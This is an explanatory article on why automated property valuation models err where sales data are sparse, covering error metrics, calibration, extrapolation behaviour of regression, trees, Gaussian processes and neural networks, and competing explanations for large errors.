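# How automated property valuation models fail where sales data are sparse

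## How automated valuation works and how its errors are measured

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's market value from recorded data, without an appraiser's judgement. The International Association of Assessing Officers' *Standard on Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (2018) adds that people collect the data beforehand and separately, so in practice nobody visits the house. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models*, a Brookings Institution report by Brown and Engler (2023), traces statistical models of land value to at least 1922 and similar models for homes to the 1970s. Vendors have sold AVMs widely since the late 1980s. Their estimates are close to the sale price for most homes but badly wrong for some, and anyone with the records can check an estimate once the home sells.

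### Who uses the estimates

Mortgage lenders use AVMs to compare the size of a loan with the value of the home securing it. For most of the technology's history, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most US mortgages, usually also required a certified appraiser to inspect the home. Brown and Engler describe both companies as increasingly permissive about this requirement. Home equity loans and credit lines often involve no appraiser, so lenders rely more on the AVM's figure.

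Listing sites publish estimates to draw visitors. Zillow, the largest, holds data on over 124 million US homes and shows its "Zestimate" for 116 million of them. Home-buying companies such as Opendoor use AVMs to help buy homes quickly from owners. Tax assessors have the least flexibility because they need a value for every home, including one that last sold forty years ago. In Wales, the model sorts homes into council tax bands, which government valuers used to do by hand. The UK's Valuation Office Agency, in *Automated Valuation Model* (2025), expects the model to save a third of the cost of a revaluation.

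### From past sales to a value

Most vendors keep their methods secret. The Cook County Assessor's Office, which values homes in and around Chicago for property tax, publishes its code, so its model is a good worked example.

The office starts with about 400,000 sales from the nine years before the valuation date, each with around 100 features, including floor area, number of bedrooms, location and flood risk. Staff try to remove outliers and sales that do not reflect the open market, such as a discounted sale to a relative, but concede that they can never be sure of catching them all. The office trains a model on the remaining sales and applies it to some 1.1 million homes, most of which have no sale in the data.

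Old prices need adjusting for time. The simplest way is to scale them by a local price index. If the local market has risen 20 percent since a home sold for $200,000, the sale counts as $240,000. Cook County instead gives the model the date of each sale as one more feature. It first tests the model on the most recent 10 percent of sales, which it has kept out of training. To value every home, it then sets each "sale date" to 1 January of the assessment year and has the model predict the price on that day. Afterwards it rounds the values, typically to the nearest $1,000, and staff review them by hand.

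The model itself can take several forms. The oldest is regression on property features, which economists call a hedonic model. It treats a price as a sum of contributions:

price = base + (a × floor area) + (b × bathrooms) + … + error

The computer chooses the values of a, b and the rest that minimise the error on past sales, usually measured as the sum of squared errors. With a base of $50,000, $150 per square foot and $20,000 per bathroom (invented figures), a 1,000-square-foot home with one bathroom is valued at $220,000. Other versions multiply instead of adding, so a second bathroom raises the price by a percentage.

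A comparable-sales model works much as an appraiser does. It finds recent sales of similar nearby homes, adjusts their prices for the differences and combines them. The Welsh model, which values 1.5 million homes using about 200,000 sales, combines this method with regression. The regression produces a first estimate, with a spatial component for the effect of location. A second model, built to reflect valuers' views of what makes two homes alike, then finds the most similar homes that have sold. If the regression underestimated their prices, the agency's system raises the estimate. The regression's errors on those sales are also used to calculate a reliability score, and human valuers review the batches of homes where the score is poor or the value is near the edge of a tax band.

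Gradient boosted trees are now a common choice, and Cook County moved its whole residential model to them in 2021. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the living area is below 1,224.5 square feet, to sort homes into groups called leaves. Every home in a leaf gets the same value, which the training process derives from past sales. A single tree gives a crude estimate, so boosting adds a second tree that corrects the errors of the first, then a third that corrects the remaining errors, and so on. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

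The Cook County Assessor's Office works through the valuation of a real house in *finding comps*. The first tree puts it at $184,306 and the second adds $3,322, for a total of $187,627 after rounding; the house had sold for $189,900. In the first tree it shares a leaf with houses built in 1959 and 2008, and the office says an appraiser would probably laugh at those comparables. Later trees separate it from those houses. By the tenth tree, none of the ten other sales in the example shares every leaf with the target house, and the closest two share six leaves out of ten. So an estimate doesn't rest on a clearly defined set of sales, and some sales count for more than others. The model produces a value as readily for a home with hardly any relevant sales as for one with hundreds.

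### Five invented sales

Suppose a lender asks an AVM to value six homes that are about to sell. The program returns values for five of them but not the sixth. The last column shows the vendor's forecast of the AVM's error.

| Home | Sale price | Estimate | Signed error | Absolute error | Forecast standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300,000 | $306,000 | +2% | 2% | 5% |
| B | $250,000 | $242,500 | −3% | 3% | 6% |
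| C | $400,000 | $416,000 | +4% | 4% | 5% |
| D | $200,000 | $190,000 | −5% | 5% | 6% |
| E | $150,000 | $240,000 | +60% | 60% | 8% |

The signed error is the estimate minus the price, divided by the price, so a positive error means the AVM overestimated the price. The average over many homes shows whether the AVM tends to estimate too high or too low. Here the average is +11.6 percent, nearly all of it from home E. The absolute error drops the sign, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out when averaged.

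Vendors like to advertise the median absolute percentage error, which half of all estimates stay below. In the table it is 4 percent, and it would still be 4 percent if the error on home E were 6 percent or 600 percent. The share of estimates within 10 percent, which is 80 percent here, shows that one in five missed by more than that, but not by how much. The average absolute error, 14.8 percent, reflects the large error on home E but doesn't describe any of the five homes very well. Readers who care about large errors need a direct measure of them, such as the share of estimates that miss by more than 20 percent.

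Zillow's published median error for homes not on the market was 7.01 percent in July 2025. Only 62.7 percent of those estimates came within 10 percent of the sale price and 83.2 percent within 20 percent, so about one in six missed by more than 20 percent. If the same share applies to unsold homes, nearly 20 million homes have estimates that far off. The median error also varies by segment, meaning a group of properties defined by place, price, type or age. It was 4.27 percent in Las Vegas and 12.03 percent in Vermont.

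For homes already listed for sale, Zillow's median error was 1.83 percent. The error is lower for these homes because the program uses listing data, presumably the asking price above all, so its accuracy partly reflects a human's valuation. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide by Firks, reports that Zillow's median errors a year later, in August 2026, were 1.78 percent for homes on the market and 7.20 percent for homes off it, which is very little change.

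The sixth home, the one without a value, matters for the hit rate, the share of requested properties for which a model returns any value. Here it is five out of six, or 83 percent. A vendor can improve every other number by declining the hard cases. Brown and Engler report that Fitch Ratings found seven vendors' models within 10 percent of the price for at least 95 percent of a test set, and also that the vendor HouseCanary thought an AVM alone could properly value only 40 percent of homes. Those two claims are compatible if the test set was full of easy homes, and an accuracy figure without a hit rate should always raise that suspicion. (Declining is often the right thing to do. The IAAO recommends giving no estimate where a home falls outside what the sales can support.)

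None of these measures can test valuations of homes that don't sell. New-build homes make up a larger share of the Welsh sales than of the housing stock. Cook County's staff check whether a home's recorded features predict that it sold in the last two years, but they point out that sold homes may also have fresh paint or renovations that the records don't show.

### Too few sales, and sales that disagree

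An estimate can be wrong because the model had too little data to learn from, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. It can also be wrong because similar homes sell for different amounts, which is called aleatoric uncertainty and remains however much data the model has. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) mentions bidding strategies and the weather around the day of the open house as influences on the final price.

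A small calculation shows how they combine. Say that the prices of truly comparable homes scatter around their common level with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and that the model values a home by averaging *n* independent sales of such homes. The typical error is then

10% × √(1 + 1/*n*)

This gives an error of 14.1 percent with one sale, 11.2 percent with four, and 10.05 percent with a hundred, and the error never drops below 10 percent. So, at least in this simplest case, having one comparable sale instead of a hundred makes the error about 40 percent larger, which is far too little to account for home E.

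But the formula assumes that the sales are comparable, and this assumption fails in sparse regions, which are combinations of location and property features with few or no sales in the training data. Valuing a three-bedroom house from sales of two- and four-bedroom houses on the same street is interpolation, or prediction between similar cases. Valuing a lone mansion from those same sales is extrapolation, or prediction for a property unlike those in the data. The error then depends on whether the pattern in the sales also holds for the mansion, which cannot be determined from those sales.

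Extrapolation is easy to miss when a house's price and location are each common but rarely occur together. More than 90 percent of Cook County properties sell for between $50,000 and $2.5 million, so a $400,000 house is ordinary for the county. In New Trier township, however, the average sale in 2021 was around $1.2 million, and houses near the county average rarely sell. The assessor's office warns that its model is more likely to overvalue these houses. Counting sales across the county does not reveal the problem either. The IAAO asks for at least five sales per variable in the model, preferably fifteen, and Cook County has roughly 4,000 per variable.

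The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the records include. If nobody records whether a kitchen is new, the price difference between homes with new and old kitchens looks like random variation. Recording whether each kitchen is new might reduce that variation, though adding more sales would not.

### When a stated range deserves belief

Many AVMs provide an estimate of their own reliability. The forecast standard deviation (FSD) in the table is a vendor's estimate of the spread of a given valuation's percentage errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of prices should fall within one FSD of the estimate. A confidence score condenses similar information into a rating, traditionally on a scale the vendor chooses. In August 2025, MISMO, the US mortgage industry's standards body, issued its *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard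 and Guidance* to try to get everyone to calculate the score the same way. Zillow gives a price range instead. In its own example, an estimate of $260,503 has a range of $226,638 to $307,394, or 13 percent below to 18 percent above.

A model's price ranges are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that their stated reliability matches their actual reliability. For example, 90 percent ranges should contain the price 90 percent of the time. (The IAAO uses "calibration" to mean fitting a model's coefficients.) The share of prices that fall inside the ranges is called the coverage. A model is overconfident if its ranges are too narrow for their stated reliability.

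Four of the five homes in the table, A to D, sold within one FSD of their estimates. That is 80 percent coverage against an expected 68 percent, so the vendor's FSDs look, if anything, too large. Yet home E sold for 37.5 percent less than its estimate, a miss of almost five times its FSD. If errors followed a bell curve, a miss that large would occur about three times in a million. A vendor can therefore have good coverage overall and still greatly understate its uncertainty about one kind of home. Hjort and colleagues study this problem in 26,362 Oslo apartment sales, where conformal prediction, a standard method for building ranges, can meet its 90 percent target across the city with ranges that are too wide in some districts and too narrow in others.

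### What went wrong with home E?

There are at least four possible explanations, and people who study AVMs disagree about how much each one matters. One is that the model may have had hardly any sales of homes like E. Cook County's staff offer this thin-data explanation for the top and bottom of their market.

Or E may have a ruined interior that no database records, a problem that more sales data would not fix. The same staff say that over 98 percent of their properties have the same condition rating, which makes the rating useless, so a run-down mansion may be valued far too high.

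A third possibility is that the problem lies in the prices themselves. Brown and Engler argue that even an AVM with perfect accuracy in minority communities could entrench the effects of redlining, the historical denial of mortgages to Black neighbourhoods, because it is trained on past prices. This concern is serious but hard to test with the measures above. If prejudice lowers both past and present prices, an estimate that matches those lowered prices is counted as accurate.

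A human appraiser might have done no better. *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy* (Martin, 2026) reported that, across 1.17 million Australian lending records, AVMs landed within 10 percent of a benchmark about as often as full inspections did. However, the analysis came from Cotality, which sells AVMs, and the share of valuations within 10 percent could hide a home like E. Still, human appraisers are a weaker standard than they look. Brown and Engler cite several analyses in which 30 percent of appraisals matched the contract price exactly when the appraiser knew it.

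Of the four, the lender could check only for thin data before E sold, by looking for a gap in the training data around E.

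## What a price model does where it has few or no sales

Extrapolation can explain the $240,000 estimate for home E, a $150,000 house, while averaging too few comparable sales adds too little error to explain it. When a home lies outside the range of the sales, its estimate depends on the form of the model, and no data limit how far the estimate can be from the real price. A tree model, for example, would value home E at about $240,000 if the nearest homes in its training data had sold for about that much.

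This is the best argument for the view that the worst errors come from extrapolation. It is also useful in practice, because someone who knows what kind of model a vendor uses can often predict which way it will err.

### Too few sales, or the wrong ones

A home can have few comparable sales because few similar homes exist. If a district has only one castle, for example, better record-keeping will not produce comparables for it. In other cases, there are plenty of similar homes but the model lacks their sale prices, either because the owners seldom sell or because the government doesn't publish the prices.

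Statisticians call this second problem covariate shift: the mix of properties in the training data differs from the mix that the model has to value. In symbols, with *x* for a property's recorded features,

p_sales(*x*) ≠ p_stock(*x*), while p(price | *x*) stays the same

Under the last condition, two homes with the same features would fetch the same price on average, even if one is of a type that sells often and the other isn't. Tax assessors face this mismatch between types of homes that sell often and types that don't every year.

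Suppose large old houses make up 5 percent of a town's homes but only 1 percent of its sales, and an AVM's average error is 6 percent on ordinary homes and 30 percent on large old ones (all invented figures). Its average error is then 6.2 percent over the sales but 7.2 percent over all the town's homes. The usual correction weights each sale by p_stock(*x*)/p_sales(*x*), which here means counting each sale of a large old house five times. This corrects the estimate of average error, and if the modeller also uses the weights in training, the model fits those houses more closely. But counting four sales as twenty adds no new data, and if no such house has sold, there is no sale to weight. The correction also fails if sold homes differ from unsold ones in ways the data don't record, such as the fresh paint that Cook County's staff mention.

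Covariate shift and extrapolation can occur separately. New-build homes make up too large a share of the Welsh sales, but older Welsh homes presumably sell in large numbers too, so a model can still learn their prices. In the castle's case there is no shift to correct, but the model still has to extrapolate.

### A 300-square-metre house

Suppose every home sold in a town measures between 50 and 150 square metres. Prices average €100,000 plus €2,000 per square metre, and individual sales vary around this average with a standard deviation of €30,000. A lender wants to value a house of 300 square metres. Researchers would call this house out-of-distribution, meaning that the process that produced the training data would rarely or never produce a house like it.

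Linear regression finds the line and extends it, giving an estimate of 100,000 + 2,000 × 300, or €700,000. That's correct if the pattern continues, but buyers may well pay less for the two-hundredth square metre than for the hundredth. If each metre beyond 150 adds only €1,000, the house is worth €550,000 and the estimate is 27 percent too high. Both price rules give the same price for every home that has sold, so there is no way to tell from the sales which is right.

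Regression does come with a textbook formula for the error of a single prediction, and it extends the formula for averaging *n* sales by one term:

typical error = *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

Here *s* is the scatter around the line, *x̄* is the average size of the sold homes and the sum runs over all the sales. The new term grows with the difference between the home's size and the average. With a hundred sales spread evenly over the range, the typical error is about €30,000 for a 100-square-metre home and €36,500 for the 300-square-metre house. The 95 percent range for the house runs from roughly €630,000 to €770,000, which does not include €550,000. The formula allows for an error in the slope of the line but assumes the line is straight.

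Other formulas fit the same sales almost as well. Because house prices are skewed, modellers often fit the logarithm of the price, which means each extra square metre multiplies the price by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Fitted to the average prices in this example, such a formula stays within 5 percent of the straight line between 50 and 150 square metres. Fifty sales are too few to tell the two apart reliably. But at 300 square metres, the logarithmic formula gives about €1.15 million.

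### Trees stop at the last leaf

A decision tree only compares floor area with thresholds, which lie between the sizes of homes that have sold. Suppose the highest threshold is 140 square metres. The tree then groups the 300-square-metre house with the sold homes of 140 to 150 square metres and gives it their average price, about €390,000. It would give a house of 3,000 square metres the same estimate. For the 300-square-metre house, the estimate is 44 percent too low if the house is worth €700,000 and 29 percent too low if it is worth €550,000.

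Combining many trees doesn't change this. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the sales and averages their predictions. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that a forest's value for a point outside the data therefore stays close to the values of the nearest training samples. Boosting adds the trees' predictions instead of averaging them, but each tree's prediction is constant beyond its last threshold, so the sum is constant too.

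The tree model's flat estimate can be more accurate than the straight line's. In this example, it is closer whenever the house is worth less than €545,000, which is the case if each square metre beyond 150 adds less than about €970. For a lender, an estimate that is too low for a big house is also the safer error, since the collateral is worth more than the lender thinks.

Errors at the bottom of the market are more worrying. Under the same price rule, a 30-square-metre studio is worth €160,000, but the lowest leaf might hold homes of 50 to 60 square metres, with an average price of €210,000. The model would then overvalue the studio by 31 percent, an error in the same direction as home E's. When property tax is based on such valuations, owners of the cheapest homes pay too much and owners of the most expensive homes pay too little. *Fair Property Tax* (2026), a study of Cook County's model,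 notes that the standard training objective, the average squared error in log price, has no term that directly controls such trends.

One remedy mentioned in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) is a piecewise linear tree, which fits a small regression in each leaf. However, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, warn that linear leaves can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially when a leaf holds few or biased observations. If the top leaf in the example contains ten homes between 140 and 150 square metres, their sizes are too similar to reliably separate the effect of size from the €30,000 scatter in prices. Extending that leaf's line to 300 square metres gives an estimate with a typical error of roughly half a million euros.

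*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) combines a forest with a penalised regression fitted to all the data, so that a known relationship can supply the trend outside the data's range. This is much more stable than fitting a line to ten homes. But, as with the straight line, somebody has to know that the relationship holds for large houses.

### Why the trees in a forest agree

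The spread of estimates across a forest's trees is an unreliable measure of uncertainty, because the estimates can be close together and all far from the true value. For example, three trees with their last thresholds at 138, 140 and 142 square metres might value the 300-square-metre house at €388,000, €390,000 and €392,000. These estimates span only €4,000, but even if the house is worth only €550,000, all three are at least €158,000 too low.

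The trees' estimates agree because every resample comes from the same sales, none of which was of a house above 150 square metres. The spread between the trees shows how much the estimate would change with a different sample of similar homes, but it gives almost no information about other kinds of home. Each tree gives the 300-square-metre house exactly the same value as a 149-square-metre one, so the spread is the same for both.

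*Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) reports this overconfidence in an experiment with forests of 25 trees, trained on a problem from numerical inference with two input features. At test points in regions with no training data, the spread between the trees' predictions in an ordinary random forest was still quite low. Extremely randomised trees, which choose their split points partly at random, were less overconfident, but their uncertainty rose less smoothly.

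The researchers' own method, the Mondrian forest, places splits only within the range of the training points in each branch. A new point outside that range can leave the branch before it reaches a leaf, and is more likely to do so the farther it is from the data. Its prediction is then based on a broader group of training points and is less certain, so uncertainty grows smoothly with distance, as it should. But the estimate itself is no better, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concede that forests with constant leaves, including theirs, can't predict outside the range of observed values.

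*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) describes a partial exception for ordinary forests. If the split points are randomised, the variance grows with distance from the observed data. This should help with a gap between sales, for instance if homes of 100 and 150 square metres have sold in a town but none in between. The growth should stop beyond the largest home sold, because there is no further gap in which to place a split point.

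### Kriging falls back to the average

A Gaussian process, which geographers and mining engineers call kriging, treats the prices of similar or nearby homes as correlated. The modeller specifies a prior, which is the average price and spread assumed before seeing any sales, and a rule for how fast the correlation fades with distance. The estimate starts at the average and moves towards the prices of nearby sales, with the nearest usually counting most. Far from all the sales, the correlations are close to zero, so the sales have little effect on the estimate. Andonovikj and colleagues state that, in common versions of the method, the estimate then returns to the prior average and its variance rises to the prior variance.

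Suppose the modeller sets the prior average and spread to match the town's sale prices, at €300,000 and about €65,000. If the correlation fades out over about 50 square metres, the estimate for the 300-square-metre house is €300,000, which is even worse than the tree model's. But the typical error attached to that estimate is more than twice the one for a home in the middle of the data, so a lender who looks at the range can see that the estimate is less certain, which the forest's output would not have shown.

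The 95 percent range is still too narrow. It runs from about €170,000 to €430,000, which includes neither €550,000 nor €700,000. The range can be no wider than the spread of the prior, which the modeller here took from small and medium-sized homes. If the prior average rose with floor area, the estimate would be close to the straight line's and carry the same risks. *An accuracy-runtime trade-off comparison of scalable Gaussian process approximations for spatial data* (Rambelli and Sigrist, 2025) reports that, on 25,357 house sales in Lucas County, Ohio, a Gaussian process had an error in log price of about 0.32 among the training sales and 0.60 in areas held out of training.

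Andonovikj and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both methods by putting a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree. They trained this model on a made-up linear function of three inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between 1.3 and 2. Its error there was substantially lower than that of a tree with constant leaves, and its uncertainty rose with distance from the training data. However, every true value in that test was higher than any in the training data, and a tree with constant leaves cannot predict above the highest value it was trained on. A linear target also suits any method that can continue a trend. Testing both models on a function that bends just outside the training data, as house prices may, would be more informative.

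### Neural networks continue the last piece

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Adding these units together gives a function made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The number of pieces is finite, so the outermost ones go on forever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. So if a network fits the town's prices well, its estimate for the 300-square-metre house would be close to €700,000.

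*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns *y* = *x*² from values of *x* between −3 and 3. The last piece of the network's fit roughly follows the line 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 that line gives 27, but the correct value is 36, and the gap keeps growing as *x* increases. Networks of sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, also level off outside the data, though in this experiment they did so at around 20 and 23 rather than at 9, the highest value in the training range.

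According to the same work, a network extrapolates correctly when it can represent the true pattern exactly and the training data determine which pattern that is. A ReLU network meets both conditions for *y* = |*x*|, which has a single bend, if the bend lies inside the training range. It then extrapolates with almost no error.

If house prices rise by €2,000 per square metre up to 150 square metres and by €1,000 per square metre after that, a ReLU network could represent the bend perfectly. But the sales data stop at 150 square metres, so the network can fit them without a bend there. Using a bigger network or adding a million more sales of homes under 150 square metres would not help. The model needs a few sales of houses around 200 square metres, where the bend affects the price.

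Extra data do help inside the range they cover. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on *y* = *x*² with between 5 and 150 evenly spaced points. From the smallest set to the largest, the error fell about eightfold, although the number of useful bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mostly helped put the bends in the right places. A network with a handful of large-house sales may likewise fit one long straight segment through a stretch where prices curve.

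Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, are an exception. Kang and colleagues found that as the input becomes less familiar, these networks' predictions tend towards a constant close to the best single guess for the whole training set. An AVM that uses photographs might therefore value a very strange house at about the average price. Rocha and colleagues, who discuss these results, consider this in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

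For the 300-square-metre house, the different models come out as follows.

| Model | Estimate | Error if worth €700,000 | Error if worth €550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | €700,000 | 0% | +27% |
| Regression on log price | €1,152,000 | +65% | +109% |
| Tree ensemble | €390,000 | −44% | −29% |
| Gaussian process, constant average | €300,000 | −57% | −45% |
| ReLU network | about €700,000 | about 0% | about +27% |

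All five would do well on a random test set from the same town. A crude check is to compare several models of different kinds. If they agree on ordinary homes but give wildly different values for one house, the data probably do not determine its price. Agreement between two models of the same kind is much weaker evidence that the data do determine a price.

### Far from the data in what sense?

A sceptic can object that if the extrapolation view were right, large errors would be more common than they are. Sorting each of fifteen features into three levels, such as small, medium and large, gives 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. Cook County's 400,000 sales can fill at most 3 percent of them, and the county records around 100 features. A great many homes must therefore have, or be close to, combinations with no sales, yet most AVM estimates come within 10 percent of the price.

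Most combinations of features presumably don't matter. If a garage adds roughly the same amount to any house, a model can learn its effect from one group of homes and apply it to another, even if no home with the same combination of garage, roof and basement has sold. Extrapolation causes errors when the value of one feature depends on another, as with a $400,000 house in New Trier township, or when a home falls outside the range of the sales data on a feature that matters a lot, as with the 300-square-metre house.

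This answer is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. Counting nearby sales is no longer enough, because someone has to decide which differences between homes count as distance. Every check that measures distance or density depends on that choice. The choice can also change the estimate itself, most clearly in the case of location.

### Three French departments without prices

France's public database of property sales, DVF, omits sales in three eastern departments, Bas-Rhin, Haut-Rhin and Moselle. Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio (2026), in *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling*, used this gap to see what a boosted tree model does in a region where it has no prices.

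The study trained its model on 80 percent of a set of 200,000 sales from 2017 to 2023, using features such as floor area, number of rooms, date of sale, latitude and longitude. To isolate the effect of location, it then changed the location of every property in the dataset to a given postal code and averaged the model's predictions. Repeating this for each postal code produces a map of how the model's predictions vary with location alone.

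In the three missing departments, the map showed large flat blocks. The model had no sales there to form new splits on latitude or longitude, so it gave each place the effect of the nearest area with training data. The researchers call the result unrealistic. As with the 300-square-metre house, the model reused the values of its last leaves, so Strasbourg, a large city on the German border, got the location effect of whichever part of the trained area shared those leaves.

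The researchers then replaced the coordinates with learned location features, known as embeddings. They had trained a separate neural network on satellite images and OpenStreetMap data for 95,857 places across Europe. The map data included counts of nearby shops, schools, health services and similar amenities. The network learned to turn a pair of coordinates into a short list of numbers (32 in the version used for the maps) that matches the images and amenity counts for that place. It was trained without prices, but it covered the three departments because images and map data exist for them.

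These features changed the map considerably. The location effect was lower in the rural middle of the region and higher along the German border, where the larger cities are. The model could now treat Strasbourg as a city and apply what it had learned from other French cities. In a sense it was no longer extrapolating, since a place far away on the map may still closely match many others when seen from above.

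That works only if similar-looking places have similar prices, which nobody could check here. Holvoet and colleagues say that no transaction prices were available in the missing departments, so they could assess the pattern of prices but not the level. Their evidence for the pattern is that it fits what people know about the region's geography, which is fairly weak evidence. A satellite image would not show, for instance, how much Swiss salaries push up prices in the villages near Basel.

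The features did improve accuracy where there were prices to check against. On the 20 percent of sales kept for testing, the best version reduced the boosted model's squared error in log price by about 7 percent, from 0.1415 to 0.1310. Simpler models improved more, and linear regression's error fell by 21 percent. But learned features from AlphaEarth, a large general-purpose model of the earth's surface, increased the boosted model's error to 0.1754. These test sales also came from the same places as the training sales. *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods* (Ahmed and Hawkins, 2026) confirms for Toronto and for Islamabad and Rawalpindi that random splits of this kind overstate accuracy.

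The dataset also has no sales below €100,000 or above €2 million, presumably because somebody filtered them out. The researchers did not examine this gap. A tree model trained on those sales would almost certainly overvalue a €60,000 cottage in the rural centre of France, however good the model's location features were.

The paper has only one test on places outside the training data where the answers were known, and it uses flood insurance claims in Belgium, not house prices. The researchers held out whole postal codes, and the embeddings improved the boosted model's error measure by about 2 percent. They picked the postal codes at random, so most probably had neighbours in the training data, which made the task easier than valuing Strasbourg. A closer test for house prices would hide a few French departments whose sales are public, train both versions of the model on the rest, and compare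 their estimates with the real prices.

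## Other explanations: missing information, biased prices and the human benchmark

Hiding the sales of a few French departments would show how large a model's errors are in places without prices, but not how much of the error comes from extrapolation, because models also make large errors in places with thousands of sales. The other three views of home E therefore remain possible: the records left something out, the sale prices are unfair, or a human appraiser would have done no better.

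### Which errors can more sales reduce?

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) defines a home's true value as the average price it would fetch if its owner could sell it thousands of times. The one real sale price will differ from that average by chance, depending for instance on who happened to be looking that month.

Now suppose someone trains the same model on many random samples of sales and has each version value one kind of home. The average squared gap between estimate and price has four parts:

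expected squared error = price noise + missing information + bias² + variance

Price noise is the chance variation in sale prices around a home's true value. Missing information is the variation in true value among homes with identical records. Textbooks usually combine these two as scatter. For homes with a given set of features, bias is the gap between the model's average estimate across all training samples and the homes' average price. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one training sample to the next.

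The table gives invented figures for the typical size of each part, as a percentage of the home's value. Each total is the square root of the sum of the parts' squares.

| Part | Ordinary home | Home in a sparse region | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price noise | 6% | 6% | Nothing the modeller can do |
| Missing information | 10% | 10% | Recording more features |
| Bias | 3% | 35% | Sales of similar homes, or a better formula |
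| Variance | 4% | 12% | More sales, above all of similar homes |
| Total | 12.7% | 38.8% | |

With unlimited sales of similar homes and a flexible enough model, bias and variance would vanish and each home's total error would fall to 11.7 percent. Perfect records of each home's condition would instead cut the ordinary home's error to 7.8 percent but leave the other home's at 37.5 percent.

That result depends on which cause the 35 percent is assigned to. These figures follow the extrapolation view, which attributes it to bias. If missing information is the main cause instead, the 35 percent and the 10 percent in that column swap places. The total would still be 38.8 percent, but perfect records would reduce it to 16.7 percent, and unlimited sales only to 35.5 percent. The cause therefore can't be identified from the size of the error, but it might be identified from how the error changes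 when sales or features are added.

### Two houses with the same record

Buyers tour a house, hire an inspector and bargain over what they find, but tax assessors usually have to work from the building's exterior and its permits. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) consider poor data and simple models the main reasons US assessors overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

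Suppose a town has thousands of houses with the same recorded size, age and location. Half have new interiors and sell for $300,000, and half are run-down and sell for $200,000. The estimate with the smallest squared error is $250,000 for all of them. That is 25 percent too high for the run-down houses and 17 percent too low for the renovated ones. Adding ten thousand more such sales to the data would not reduce these errors.

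*Fair Property Tax* proves a general version of this. Let *Y* be the logarithm of the price, *X* the recorded features and *e\** the error of the best possible predictor, which always gives the average log price of homes with those features. Then

Cov(*e\**, *Y*) = −E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The right-hand side is the average scatter with a minus sign. As long as homes with the same record sell for different prices, even the best predictor tends to overvalue homes that sell for low prices and undervalue those that sell for high prices.

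Tree models produce the same pattern for another reason, since they give the smallest homes the average price of their lowest leaf. A model that overvalues cheap houses may therefore have too few cheap sales or too little information about cheap houses, and it is impossible to tell which from the pattern alone. Part of the pattern may also come from unusually low sale prices. If only one bidder turned up and the house sold for very little, the estimate may be closer to the true value than the price is.

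The same study, two of whose authors work for the Cook County Assessor's Office, also gave more weight in training to the cheapest and most expensive sales. This roughly halved a standard measure of the pattern on held-out sales but raised the error in log price by 3.1 percent. The correction is useful, but it could not separate the run-down houses from the renovated ones.

### How noisy is one sale price?

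Researchers can use repeat sales to tell price noise from missing information. Layout, view and anything else that stays the same cancel out when they compare two sales of the same house.

Giacoletti, in *Idiosyncratic Risk in Housing Markets*, did this for Los Angeles, San Diego and the San Francisco area, using houses resold between 2001 and 2012. He combined the sales with records of remodelling permits and removed the effects of citywide and local price movements. If the remaining variation came from slow decay or small unrecorded improvements, it should have grown with the years between sales, but it did not. Giacoletti concludes that a single shock, probably at the time of sale, fits the data better. This shock accounted for up to 60 percent of the volatility in owners' gains after one year and at most 20 percent after five, because citywide price movements kept growing while the shock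 did not.

Noise also varies from place to place. Cheung, Galimberti and Vermeulen (2024), in *Evidence on the determinants and variation of idiosyncratic risk in housing markets*, analysed about a million repeat sales in New Zealand. The house-specific part of price changes was 25 percent larger on the remote West Coast than in Auckland, and 8 percent larger for a house at the 10th percentile of price than for a median one. It was also larger in regions with more atypical houses and poorer internet access, which the researchers used as a sign of poor information. Controlling for changes such as added bedrooms made little difference.

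Even a perfect model would have larger errors where buyers are few and houses unusual, so larger errors in thin markets don't by themselves show that models extrapolate badly. But raising the price noise in the table by a quarter, from 6 to 7.5 percent, increases the sparse home's total error only from 38.8 to 39.1 percent. Noise of that size cannot explain a 60 percent error like home E's.

### Adding photographs, descriptions and condition

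The most direct test of the missing-information view is to add features to the data while keeping the same sales. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this with 52,917 Australian sales from 2021 to 2023. The basic records had 29 features, including bedrooms, coordinates and local incomes. A language model extracted more details from the listing descriptions, such as recent renovations, luxury finishes or a view, and an image model turned about 264,000 photos into numerical features.

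A boosted tree model using only the basic records had a root-mean-square error of 0.294 on a normalised price scale. Adding the text reduced the error to 0.158, adding the photos instead reduced it to 0.156, and adding both reduced it to 0.125. Together, the text and photos cut the mean squared error by 82 percent without any additional sales.

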